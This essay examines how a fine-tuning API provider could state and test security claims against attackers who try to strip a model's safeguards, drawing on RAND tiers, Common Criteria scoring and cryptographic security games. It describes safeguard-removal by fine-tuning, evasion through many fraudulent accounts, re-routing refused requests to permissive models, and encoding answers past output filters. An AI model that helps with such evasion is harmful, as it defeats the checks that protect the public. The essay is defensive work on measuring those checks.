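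Staff could presumably carry customers' files into the protected network after checking them. The draft SL5 standard requires automated and human checks of all outside data for hostile content. But Thiergart and colleagues, who are drafting the standard, write that the best available measures are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, and they list reliable detection as an open question. A provider that claimed to screen out a state's training data would be claiming to have solved a problem that they consider unsolved.

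### Scoring the attack instead of the attacker

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, take a different approach. Evaluators look for ways to break a product and score how demanding each one is. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) calls this score the attack potential. It is the sum of the points for five factors:

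- **Elapsed time** covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out.
- **Expertise** is general skill, from a layman to several experts in different fields.
- **Knowledge of the target** is information about this particular product, from public documents to secrets that only a few individuals know.
- **Window of opportunity** is how much access the attack needs, which also affects the risk of detection.
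- **Equipment** ranges from things anyone can get, including downloaded software, to custom-made tools.

A total of 0 to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and more than 24 is beyond High. A product can claim to resist only attackers below the band of the easiest attack that works. For example, if an attack worth 21 points succeeds, the product may resist Moderate attackers but not High ones, and that one attack is enough for it to fail an evaluation at High.

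*Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, explains that evaluators don't have to look for attacks harder than the claimed level. A certificate of resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers therefore doesn't show whether the product would resist Moderate ones.

Suppose a machine-learning specialist tries to strip the safeguards from a model through a fine-tuning API. The attempt succeeds if the tuned model answers more than a tenth of a fixed set of dangerous questions. The specialist succeeds after three weeks, using an ordinary account, an ordinary computer and the provider's public documentation. The specialist then publishes instructions, and someone with no particular skills follows them and succeeds in three days. The table scores both attempts with the official points.

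| Factor | Official points | Specialist | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day), 1 (a week), 2 (two weeks), 4 (a month), rising to 19 (over six months) | Three weeks: 4 | Three days: 1 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman), 3 (proficient), 6 (expert), 8 (multiple experts) | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public), 3 (restricted), 7 (sensitive), 11 (critical) | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
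| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited), 1 (under a day), 4 (under a month), 10 (a month or more) | Under a month: 4 | Under a month: 4 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard), 4 (specialised), 7 (bespoke), 9 (multiple bespoke) | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | | **14 (Moderate)** | **5 (Basic)** |

Once the specialist succeeds, the provider can't claim to resist Moderate attackers. It could still claim to resist Enhanced-Basic ones, as long as nobody finds an easier attack. Once the copier succeeds, the provider can't claim to resist even Basic attackers, although it hasn't changed anything.

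The specialist's three weeks of work could fall into any of three bands, depending on the evaluator's judgement. An evaluator who considered the specialist only proficient would give 3 points for expertise instead of 6, for a total of 11, or Enhanced-Basic. Another might decide that the provider's monitoring was so poor that the specialist ran no risk of detection, which would make the access "unlimited", worth 0 points instead of 4, for a total of 10. With both changes the total is 7, which is Basic.

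Common Criteria states that the values in its tables are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Its worked example describes a score of 1 as below Basic, although the table puts scores from 0 to 9 in Basic. The total isn't a measurement in the sense that bits of security in cryptography are meant to be, but calculating it makes evaluators show their reasoning. A reader who disagrees about the specialist's expertise can change that number and see how it affects the result.

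The provider can't assume that it would close the account before the three weeks were up. The Common Criteria allow an evaluator to treat an attack as impossible if the attacker couldn't keep access for long enough, for example because guards patrol the building. But this exception doesn't apply to a product that people can reach over a network. It seems right not to apply it to a fine-tuning API either, since a customer who loses one account can try to open another.

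### When somebody publishes the attack

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, partly because someone may publish a script on the internet. It then adds the two scores, so an attack that took experts months to find but takes a layman minutes to repeat can still get a fairly high total. The provider of a fine-tuning API would do better to publish the scores separately and, once instructions for an attack are public, base its claim on the score for repeating it.

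*Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) makes the related argument that evaluators use the smart-card method in places its designers never intended. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, which certifies the security of devices. Smart cards often share a secret key, so stealing it from one card can compromise a whole class of them. Many newer devices each have their own key, so breaking one does little damage, but an easy way to break the rest would be catastrophic.

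A fine-tuning API has the same weakness, because a method that works from one account will probably work from others until the provider fixes it. The five factors don't measure this, so a method that works once and a method that works for thousands of customers could both score 14.

O'Donoghue also lists AI agents as a new topic in judging how long an attack takes. Under Common Criteria, expertise can already substitute for time, and freely available tools can substitute for expertise. An agent that could do the specialist's work would make these factors even harder to separate. It's unclear whether an evaluator should score a layman with such an agent as a layman or as an expert. The cautious approach is to give the lower score and to let testers playing a Tier 1 attacker use any agent that such a person could afford.

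### Four levels for industrial systems

IEC 62443, a series of standards for the control systems in factories and power stations, has four security levels. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 protects against deliberate attacks by people with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation. Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to industrial systems. Level 4 protects against attackers with the same means and skills but extensive resources and high motivation. These descriptions are vaguer than RAND's because they don't include budgets or team sizes. But Level 1 covers accidents, which RAND's scale leaves out. Accidents matter for a fine-tuning API because of Tier 0 customers. The standards also distinguish the level an owner is aiming for, the level a product can provide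 if configured properly, and the level an installed system actually achieves. A provider that has good checks but switches them off for some customers would need the same distinction.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

RAND specified the attackers' resources first and then worked out the defences, which is an order worth copying. A provider that started with its test results would be tempted to define its attacker as whoever it had happened to stop. Stating the resources also helps readers who disagree with the definition. For example, a reader who thinks a typical amateur would spend $5,000 can see that a claim about OC1 doesn't cover that amateur.

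The definition of success is harder to transfer to fine-tuning. A thief either gets a usable copy of the weights or doesn't, and Common Criteria evaluators also judge each attack as a success or a failure. But a tuned model might answer 3% or 60% of a set of dangerous questions, and its answers might be vague or expert. If the provider in the example above had set the threshold at half of the questions instead of a tenth, the specialist might have failed and the service would have looked more secure. A provider should therefore fix the threshold before testing or publish results for several thresholds.

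Most of RAND's measures are meant to keep out intruders, so they do little against a paying customer. RAND lists customer fine-tuning among the settings in which a company has to protect its weights, but it explicitly leaves misuse of legitimate APIs out of scope. A few of its SL3 measures could still help, such as blocking suspicious queries and limiting how many queries each customer can make. A provider would have to retest them against misuse, because a limit that stops someone from copying a model through its answers might be far too high to stop someone who needs only a few dangerous answers.

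A company can't take back stolen weights, but the provider of a fine-tuning API can shut down a tuned model as soon as it notices misuse, because the model stays on the provider's machines. The attacker keeps any answers already received, so this advantage depends on how quickly the provider notices.

Copied methods probably cause the most trouble for a claim. RAND recognises that new insights and tools can help less capable attackers carry out existing attacks, and it marks several AI-specific vectors as likely to change quickly. But breaking into a company usually takes some skill even with a published tool, whereas following published instructions for misusing a fine-tuning API may take almost none. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security tells evaluators to search the public vulnerability databases again if their last search is 30 or more days old when they finish their report.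 A provider could apply a similar rule to published attacks on fine-tuning, but it would have to search much more often if an attacker needs only three days to copy one.

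## What can be borrowed from cryptography?

RAND built its security levels around intruders. Cryptographers often start with an attacker who has legitimate access to a system and tries to abuse it, which is closer to someone with a paid fine-tuning account. They describe a game that specifies what this attacker can and can't do.

### The game and the attacker's advantage

A digital signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Its security game has an attacker and a referee:

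1. The referee generates the two keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker picks up to q messages, one at a time, and the referee signs each of them. The attacker can study every signature before picking the next message.
3. The attacker hands in a message with a signature, and wins if the signature passes the check and the referee never signed that message.

Few real attackers could get someone to sign any message they chose. The game allows it because a scheme that is secure against such a strong attacker should also be secure against weaker ones. Cryptographers call this kind of security EUF-CMA. A stricter version, SUF-CMA, also counts a new signature on a message that was already signed as a win for the attacker.

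In some games, an attacker can often win by guessing. For example, a random guess about which of two messages was encrypted is right half the time. Cryptographers therefore measure the attacker's advantage, which is the chance of winning beyond what guessing would achieve. Guessing a signature almost never works, so in the forgery game the advantage is the chance of winning.

A concrete security claim then has this form:

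> No attacker using time t and q queries wins with advantage above ε.

Every letter stands for a number. For example, the US standards agency NIST lets designers of new signature schemes assume that an attacker sees signatures for at most 2⁶⁴ chosen messages. Collecting that many would take almost 600 years at a billion signatures a second.

The claim specifies a harm (winning), the attacker's access (what the referee will do on request), a budget (t and q) and a limit on success (ε). It covers every attacker who stays within the budget, whether a student or an intelligence agency, so it doesn't describe the attacker's skill.

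### Bits of security

Cryptographers often summarize a security claim in one number. Under a common definition, a scheme has b bits of security if every attacker's time divided by their advantage is at least 2ᵇ.

A toy lock with a 20-bit key has 2²⁰ possible keys, or about a million. If we measure time in keys tried, an attacker who tries every key takes 2²⁰ units of time and is certain to open the lock, so the ratio of time to success probability is 2²⁰. An attacker who stops after 2¹⁰ keys (about a thousand) succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰, so the ratio is again 2²⁰. The lock has 20 bits of security against both attackers, as long as nobody finds a better method than trying keys.

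Each extra bit of security doubles the work needed to break a scheme, so halving the number of bits weakens it far more than halving the work does. An attack that cut a 128-bit scheme to 64 bits would reduce the work by a factor of 2⁶⁴.

These numbers look more exact than they are. NIST expected large uncertainties in estimating the strength of post-quantum schemes, which are meant to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones, partly because someone might discover new quantum algorithms. It therefore defined five broad categories by comparison with tasks that cryptographers already understand. Breaking a category 1 scheme must be at least as hard as finding the key of AES-128, a widely used cipher, by trying every possibility. Categories 3 and 5 use the same comparison with longer AES keys, while categories 2 and 4 use the task of finding two inputs for which a standard hash function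 gives the same output. Ounsworth (2024) quotes the definition in *security category reference* as applying to "any attack that breaks the relevant security definition".

NIST estimates that searching for an AES-128 key takes 2¹⁴³ gates, or elementary logic operations. *Update on category 1 security*, a post on the mailing list for NIST's standards, puts this at roughly 6 to 10 orders of magnitude more computation than a state might manage. Cryptographers can include states in a claim without knowing much about any particular state because they leave a margin of a factor of at least a million.

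People still disagree about which schemes meet the bar, though by much less than they would about the security of a fine-tuning API. The designers of the UOV signature scheme calculated that one attack takes 2¹⁴²·⁷ operations and rounded this up to 2¹⁴³. Saarinen (2024), in *Bit security of UOV 1.0 (and MAYO)*, argued that they may have missed a trivial shortcut, which would leave the scheme a couple of bits short. *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms* called category 1 "a very close call" for the encryption scheme Kyber-512 when measured in gates, but the best known attacks also need huge amounts of memory, which a gate count leaves out.

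### Every attacker, on one assumption

Cryptographers use a proof called a reduction to make claims about all attackers, including those who will use methods that nobody has invented yet. The proof shows how to turn any program that could forge signatures into one that solves a well-known mathematical problem. If nobody can solve that problem within the budget, nobody can forge signatures within the budget either.

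Cryptographers claim that a scheme is secure if a particular problem is hard to solve. They can't prove this hardness assumption for the schemes in use, so they name the problem and invite people to attack it.

A reduction usually guarantees less security for the scheme than it assumes for the underlying problem. *Bounding the security of the FALCON signature scheme* (2026) multiplies the attacker's advantage on the underlying problem by (4Q + 1)², where Q is the number of queries, and requires the result to be at most 2⁻ᵇ for b bits of security. With a million queries, the multiplier is about 2⁴⁴, so guaranteeing 100 bits would require an advantage below about 2⁻¹⁴⁴ on the underlying problem. The same analysis covers an attacker who tries to recover the secret key, since anyone with the key can forge signatures. A provider can likewise cover more ambitious attacks by defining success as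 the easiest outcome it would still consider harmful. For example, showing that attackers can't get answers to a tenth of the dangerous questions also shows that they can't get answers to half of them.

The specification for HAWK, until recently a candidate for a US signature standard, is a good example of a complete claim. It names the security game (SUF-CMA) and a hardness assumption about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It also reports that the HAWK team's analysis "suggests" that the two proposed sizes, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, meet security categories 1 and 5. The team bases its confidence in the design on proofs and its confidence in the chosen sizes on attempts to break the scheme. The claim therefore covers unknown attack methods, although its numbers are based on known ones.

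### How HAWK's claim was corrected

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a better attack on HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't an expert on lattices. Anthropic had sent the attack to HAWK's team in June, and the team withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement, as NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* confirms.

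Anthropic says that the attack effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half. What halves is roughly the size of the lattice problem that the attacker has to solve, and the number of bits falls by less. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, give these estimates:

| Version | Cost of finding the key, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a small test version) | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
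| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ gates | 2¹⁰⁸ gates |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ gates | 2¹⁸² gates |

The figures for the test version come from Anthropic's announcement. HAWK-512 had been 7 bits above the category 1 requirement and is now 35 bits below it, so breaking it takes about 34 billion times less computation than the category requires. By the mailing list's rough estimate of how much computation a state can carry out, a state might even manage 2¹⁰⁸ gates. That comparison ignores memory, though, and Anthropic considers the attack impractical for the larger keys.

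HAWK's security claim contained a number, and the attack gave a lower one, so nobody had to argue about whether the scheme's security was still "strong". For the test version, Straznickas and Weis recovered a key in a few hours on one server. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that anyone can check a result like this by running the code. The HAWK team now labels the two categories on its website as "(initially) Targeted" and says that doubling the sizes would make the scheme uncompetitive. This is a good model for a provider whose claim has failed, because it leaves the old claim visible, marks it as withdrawn and gives the reason.

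The episode also shows that two years of failed attacks on HAWK were evidence for its security, but weaker evidence than they seemed. Green notes that the successful attack applied well-known tools more thoroughly and used no fundamentally new mathematics. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week.

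Confidence in an assumption can also fall while the claim stands. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind two existing standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack is impractical because it would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Anthropic still considers the two standards among the strongest available, but says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind both standards use, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). A provider could likewise report growing doubts about a safeguard before anyone breaks it.

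In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, aren't an immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and exact timelines, so outsiders can see what the claim covers but can't yet check it.

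### A game for a fine-tuning API

The matching game for a fine-tuning API might go like this:

1. The provider fixes the model, the training methods, the checks and the serving filters, and tells the attacker how they work. A referee fixes a set of harmful tasks and a way of marking them.
2. The attacker uploads a dataset. The provider either rejects it, with the message that any customer would get, or gives the attacker access to the tuned model. The attacker can do this up to q times, changing the data after each result.
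3. The attacker sends up to r requests to the tuned models while the filters are on.
4. The attacker hands in the results, and wins if the referee judges at least a set share of the tasks complete.

This automatically includes an adaptive attacker, who learns how the defence works and changes method in response. A test in which people write all their datasets in advance would be a different game that is easier for the provider to win.

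The natural measure of an attacker's advantage is their chance of winning with the service minus their chance without it, using the internet and any publicly available models. This is the same quantity as uplift. If attackers win 30% of the time with the service and 25% without it, their advantage is 5 percentage points.

The subtraction can make a provider's safeguards look more effective than they are. If a freely downloadable model already lets attackers win 95% of the time, no service can give them an advantage of more than 5 points, even if its safeguards do nothing. The provider of such a service could truthfully claim that it adds little risk, but not that its safeguards work. Providers should therefore publish the attackers' chances of winning with and without the service, not only the difference.

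With figures like those in the earlier example, the cryptographic claim would be that no attacker with one account, $1,000, 20 datasets and five days gains an advantage above 5 percentage points in completing a tenth of the tasks. This is much stronger than saying that fewer than 1 in 20 attackers would succeed. Suppose that 1 attacker in 25 knows a method that always works, that the other 24 always fail, and that all 25 would fail without the service. Fewer than 1 in 20 attackers then succeed, but the cryptographic claim is still false because it has to hold for the best attacker within the budget.

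### Where the comparison breaks down

The worst problem is that a fine-tuning API has no hardness assumption, meaning a well-known problem that an attacker would have to solve to misuse the service. The provider could assume that nobody with a given budget can produce a dataset that passes the checks and removes the safeguards, but that merely repeats the security claim. An assumption is useful when many people have spent years attacking it for their own reasons and have published their failures. Few people have had any reason to study one company's data filter, and most of them can't see it.

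A signature scheme also has a secret key that separates honest users from attackers, because only the key's owner can sign. In fine-tuning, a toxicologist and a poisoner may upload similar data and want the same answer, so the provider may be unable to tell them apart from the file. A cryptographic designer can usually increase security by choosing a longer key, which makes the attacker's work grow much faster than the user's. Fine-tuning providers have no equivalent setting, because a stricter filter also rejects more harmless jobs.

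The winning condition is vague as well. Everyone who checks a signature gets the same result, but deciding whether a tuned model has completed a harmful task takes judgment, and experts may disagree about an answer that is mostly right but lacks a crucial step. The judge also has to use stand-ins for real harm, because no one will build a weapon to test the instructions. An attacker whose goal isn't on the list of harmful tasks can do harm without winning the game.

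Finally, a test covers only the people who took part. If the best of 30 testers wins 3% of the time, the best possible attacker wins at least about that often, allowing for measurement error, but the test sets no upper limit. In cryptography, the reduction provides that limit if its assumption holds, and fine-tuning has no equivalent. A provider can therefore use tests to refute the claim about every attacker but not to prove it. It can support a narrower claim about attackers like its testers, along with an argument that the testers resemble the attackers it is worried about.

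The HAWK discovery makes that argument harder to defend. It cost about $100,000, which is more than a Tier 2 attacker has but well within a Tier 3 group's budget, and it improved on what two years of review had produced. A provider that tested its defences with human specialists last year can't assume that the results hold against an attacker with a strong model today.

NIST's practice of comparing an attack with a known task would be easier to borrow. A provider might claim that getting help with a chemical weapon from its tuned models takes at least as much effort as getting equally good help from a named open model. The same testers could try both, though they wouldn't cover every attacker. The comparison would also need a date because open models, unlike AES-128, improve over time. But readers would find it easier to interpret than a score on a secret list of questions.

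### What theorems say about filters

Some researchers have used cryptography and the theory of computation to ask whether filters could ever give a guarantee. Their answers are mostly negative and easy to read too much into.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study a filter that screens prompts before an untrusted model sees them. The filter must let ordinary prompts through and run significantly faster than the model. Their main theorem says that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from the innocent ones. The theorem assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a fixed amount of computing to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

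Ball and colleagues prove that a model with this weakness exists by building a special one, and they concede that its behaviour may be "contrived". They argue, fairly, that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real ones, but this doesn't show that any model on sale today has this weakness.

The theorem also concerns prompts, whereas a fine-tuning provider checks datasets. A prompt filter has to be fast because a customer is waiting, but a provider could spend hours checking a dataset with a model as powerful as the one it is about to train. The gap in computing power that the proof needs may therefore not exist. The provider also holds the weights and can examine the tuned model directly. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't achieve safety by themselves, which, if anything, supports examining the model itself.

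They prove a stronger result for models that cooperate with malicious users. In that case, under weaker assumptions, no prompt filter that runs in polynomial time (the usual theoretical meaning of "efficient") can work, even if it is slower than the model. They say such cooperation may be uncommon. The possibility is harder to dismiss for a service whose customers train the model, although the theorem doesn't show that customers could train a model to cooperate.

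The corresponding theorem for filters on answers is that for every model there exist another model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can separate the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But the theorem matters only where harm is hard to recognise. If a chemist can tell by reading an answer that it is a recipe for a nerve agent, the theorem doesn't rule out a filter that does the same. It's more troubling for answers such as long business plans, whose bad effects might appear only after somebody carries them out.

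*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, based on Rice's theorem from computer science. The theorem states that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, except for trivial properties that all programs have or none do. No filter can therefore correctly judge every program that a model might read or write. The paper acknowledges that the theorem technically doesn't apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a filter would be wrong, and antivirus software is useful despite the same limit.

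Their other theorem does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can re-encode its answer in any way a user describes, and that the filter has no information about which encodings the user can reverse. Under these assumptions, if the filter must treat an encoded harmful answer as harmful, it has to block everything or allow everything. In 2023 the researchers doubted that models followed instructions well enough for this, but that doubt is weaker now. The result covers only filters that use the answer alone, so it doesn't apply to a provider that also reads the request, examines the model's internal workings or tracks what each account does. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users.

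Both papers require a filter that never fails, even in the worst case. An assurance claim can allow some failures, as long as the provider states how many. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to this. It defines an inferential adversary, who tries to learn something dangerous from a series of answers that may each be harmless. It then measures how much more strongly the attacker believes the right answer to a dangerous question at the end than at the start. The measure is the final belief multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial belief. A rise from 10% to 90% therefore counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, though both are ninefold.

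A defence meets the definition if k interactions leak at most ε on average, for the worst choice of questions and for every attacker in a stated collection. This closely resembles concrete security, with k as the budget. If each answer can leak at most 0.01, 100 answers can leak at most 1, plus a term for any extra information that comes from combining them. The provider therefore has to know how many questions one attacker can ask, which is difficult if the attacker has several accounts.

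The guarantee makes the model less useful to honest users. One defence that achieves it randomly withholds answers. If the worst question would leak 0.5 and the permitted leakage is 0.05, the model can answer only one time in ten, which makes it a tenth as useful to honest users wherever the rule applies. A more general theorem limits what honest users can learn under any defence that meets the definition. The limit is tightest for those whose questions and existing knowledge resemble the attacker's, so a vaccine researcher would probably lose more than a novelist.

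None of this has been shown for tuned models, whose customers can add knowledge as well as ask questions. The provider would also need a list of the dangerous questions and a description of what attackers already believe about the answers. It could make a reasonable guess at what a Tier 1 attacker believes by searching the internet, but it has no comparable way to find out what a state's weapons scientists know.

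## Which attackers should the tiers separate, and may states be left out?

To misuse a fine-tuning API, an attacker needs at least two kinds of skill: enough machine learning to get a harmful tuned model past the provider's checks, and enough knowledge of the harmful domain, such as virology or hacking, to use the model's answers. A state's weapons scientists know far more about weapons than a Tier 1 attacker does, but they may know no more about training AI models. Attackers also differ in what they know about the defence and in which other AI models they can use. The table adds these four dimensions to the tiers and leaves the limits on money, time and accounts unchanged.

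| Tier | Machine learning | Harmful domain | Knowledge of the defence | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accidental) | Enough to run a job | Any, but with no harmful aim | Customer documentation | Whatever the business already uses |
| 1 (known methods) | Can follow instructions | Beginner, unless the claim says otherwise | Public documents and error messages | Whatever $1,000 buys |
| 2 (skilled individual) | Can adapt a method | Beginner or expert | Lessons from their own failed jobs | Hosted models and smaller open ones |
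| 3 (organised group) | Specialists | Specialists | Lessons from many accounts' failed jobs | The largest open models, on rented machines |
| 4 (state) | Specialists | State laboratories | May include insiders' knowledge | May include strong models of its own |

Attackers with more accounts can learn more about the defence, since someone with a hundred accounts can collect far more of a provider's failure messages than someone with one. Other models matter both because they can help with the attack and because they are the alternative against which uplift is measured.

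A claim about a tier covers only attackers who stay within all of its limits. A Tier 2 claim doesn't cover a retired banker with no relevant skills and $50,000 to spend, because that budget exceeds the tier's limit. The budget limit applies even to unskilled attackers because they could hire someone with the skills.

### Two kinds of skill

A machine-learning engineer who dropped chemistry at 16 might get a tuned model that answers dangerous questions, but couldn't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. A toxicologist who has never trained a model would spot a wrong answer and might fill in a missing step, but may never get a training file past the provider's checks.

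A test that counts how many dangerous questions the tuned model answers would record the engineer as successful, because expert graders supply the chemistry knowledge that the engineer lacks. This is a reasonable precaution, since the engineer could pass the answers to someone who understands them. But the result reflects the engineer's skill at machine learning and doesn't establish that the engineer could hurt anyone.

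Published standards tend to specify only one kind of attacker skill. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold specifies domain skill (a basic technical background) but not skill at defeating safeguards. RAND's attacker categories mostly describe skill at breaking into computers and organisations.

The two skills also don't have to belong to the same person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic found it in May after blocking a request for help with a grant application, which proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better able to escape immunity. The platform's developer handled the evasion and later used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.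 Anthropic doesn't say that the scientists intended harm, but the case shows that a domain expert can get help with evasion from a supplier.

A provider that tests only with machine-learning specialists, or only with biologists, would miss this combination. A provider's claim should state the attacker's skill in both fields. "Tier 1, beginner in biology" and "Tier 1, professional virologist" are different attackers, and the second might do much more with a tuned model that leaks only a few good answers.

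### The cost of obtaining an attack

In the earlier Common Criteria example, copying an attack was much easier than finding it, and the tiers should reflect the difficulty of copying. A provider should look for the least demanding way to obtain a working attack on the date of the claim, whether by inventing it, following instructions, paying somebody or having an AI agent build it. If any of these fits within Tier 1's limits, the claim to resist Tier 1 is false, even if inventing the attack took great skill.

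A technique that looks limited to states can spread to other attackers in less than a year. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out largely autonomous cyberattacks. By the time of the September report, Anthropic had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, and free software that anyone could download reproduced much of the tooling.

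An AI model can also lower the price of an attack that nobody has published. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October experiment in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model whose weights are public, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000, which is a Tier 1 attacker's whole budget. A research group set up the experiment, so it doesn't show that an amateur could have done the same, but the cost would not have stopped one.

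Instructions can replace skill, but they don't provide 200 accounts, a rack of chips or a contact inside the company. A defence that forces attackers to have such resources should therefore stay useful for longer after somebody publishes a way round it than one that works only because few people understand it, which could lose its value within hours.

### When AI supplies the skill

Anthropic concludes from its cyber cases that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". The cases include a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters, and a lone French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties. Another group, which included two undergraduates at a Chinese university, targeted about fifty organisations, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible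 new vulnerabilities in a month. According to Anthropic, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

These are good reasons to doubt a tier defined by what an unaided person can do, though the evidence has limits. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they aren't typical. It also couldn't observe how the same people would have done without AI. One of the undergraduates had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so they weren't all beginners. The cases are better evidence that AI lets a capable individual (Tier 2) work like an organised group (Tier 3) than that it turns a complete beginner into a specialist.

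They also concern hacking, which is a different task from removing a model's safeguards. Still, I would be surprised if AI helped much less with machine learning, which is also a kind of programming.

The provider's own records also become harder to interpret. Suppose it logs 40 crude attempts to remove safeguards and one clever one, all of which failed. This record would not show that the provider had stopped an organised group, because the clever attempt may have come from a student with a good agent, and some of the crude ones from a state employee trying the easy methods first. To support a claim about Tier 3, the provider needs a test in which it knows what resources the testers had.

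### Many accounts

A claim about Tier 1 or Tier 2 depends on how hard it is to get more accounts than the tier allows. The best public evidence on this comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says several Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to run large covert distillation campaigns in 2026. The last column below is the traffic divided by the number of accounts, so it is only a rough average.

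| Company | Accounts | Traffic | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 at the peak | Nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak | About 850 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 exchanges in ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 requests in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days | About 6 |

Six requests a day is fewer than many office workers send in a morning, so checking each of Moonshot's accounts separately would probably have revealed little wrong with the volume. That may be why Anthropic says it tries to trace accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

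Bans didn't end the campaigns either. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July. The developer of the virologists' platform returned within days of a ban, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

Anthropic can require suspicious users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. This presumably stops many people who have one account and no fake documents. It is less effective against an attacker who uses a real customer's stolen credentials, as the hacktivist did for a month, or who operates through a registered business. Anthropic says that another Chinese company, MiniMax, ran an access service through a shell company with no obvious links to its owner. A check on the shell company's registration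 might well have found nothing wrong.

These accusations come from one company, Anthropic, which has an interest in making them against its competitors. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that three US security agencies also accused Chinese AI companies of "systematic" distillation in the same week. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

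Distillation takes a very large number of requests, whereas someone who wants a model without safeguards may need only one successful training job. An attacker on a fine-tuning API could therefore need far fewer accounts. If a provider allows 20 jobs per account, an attacker with 50 accounts gets 1,000 attempts. A per-account limit caps an attacker's total attempts only if the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same attacker, so a security claim that relies on such a limit needs evidence that the provider can do this.

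A provider could reasonably demand more from fine-tuning customers than from people who only chat with a model, because there are fewer of them and most are businesses. That would make extra accounts more expensive. The provider would then have to measure the increase, for example by paying testers to try to obtain extra accounts.

### Whom ASL-3 leaves out

Since no provider can test itself against a real intelligence agency, most will want to leave Tier 4 out of their claims. Anthropic did something similar in its ASL-3 security standard on the theft of model weights. The standard covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and employees who have no access to the systems that process the weights. It also covers state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

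The standard leaves out state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or a compromised insider. It also leaves out about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop such methods, along with employees who can get access to the systems holding the weights. It therefore covers a state's hackers only when they attack Anthropic the same way they attack everyone else.

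Anthropic's stated reason for excluding the outside groups is that further testing "should confirm" that stealing the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This reason does not depend on how hard the groups are to stop.

A fine-tuning provider can't simply copy this list, which is about theft, and Anthropic's separate standard for misuse has no such list. The reason could still apply to fine-tuning, because it is about what the attacker gains from the model, however they get it. It is also a prediction that tests could contradict.

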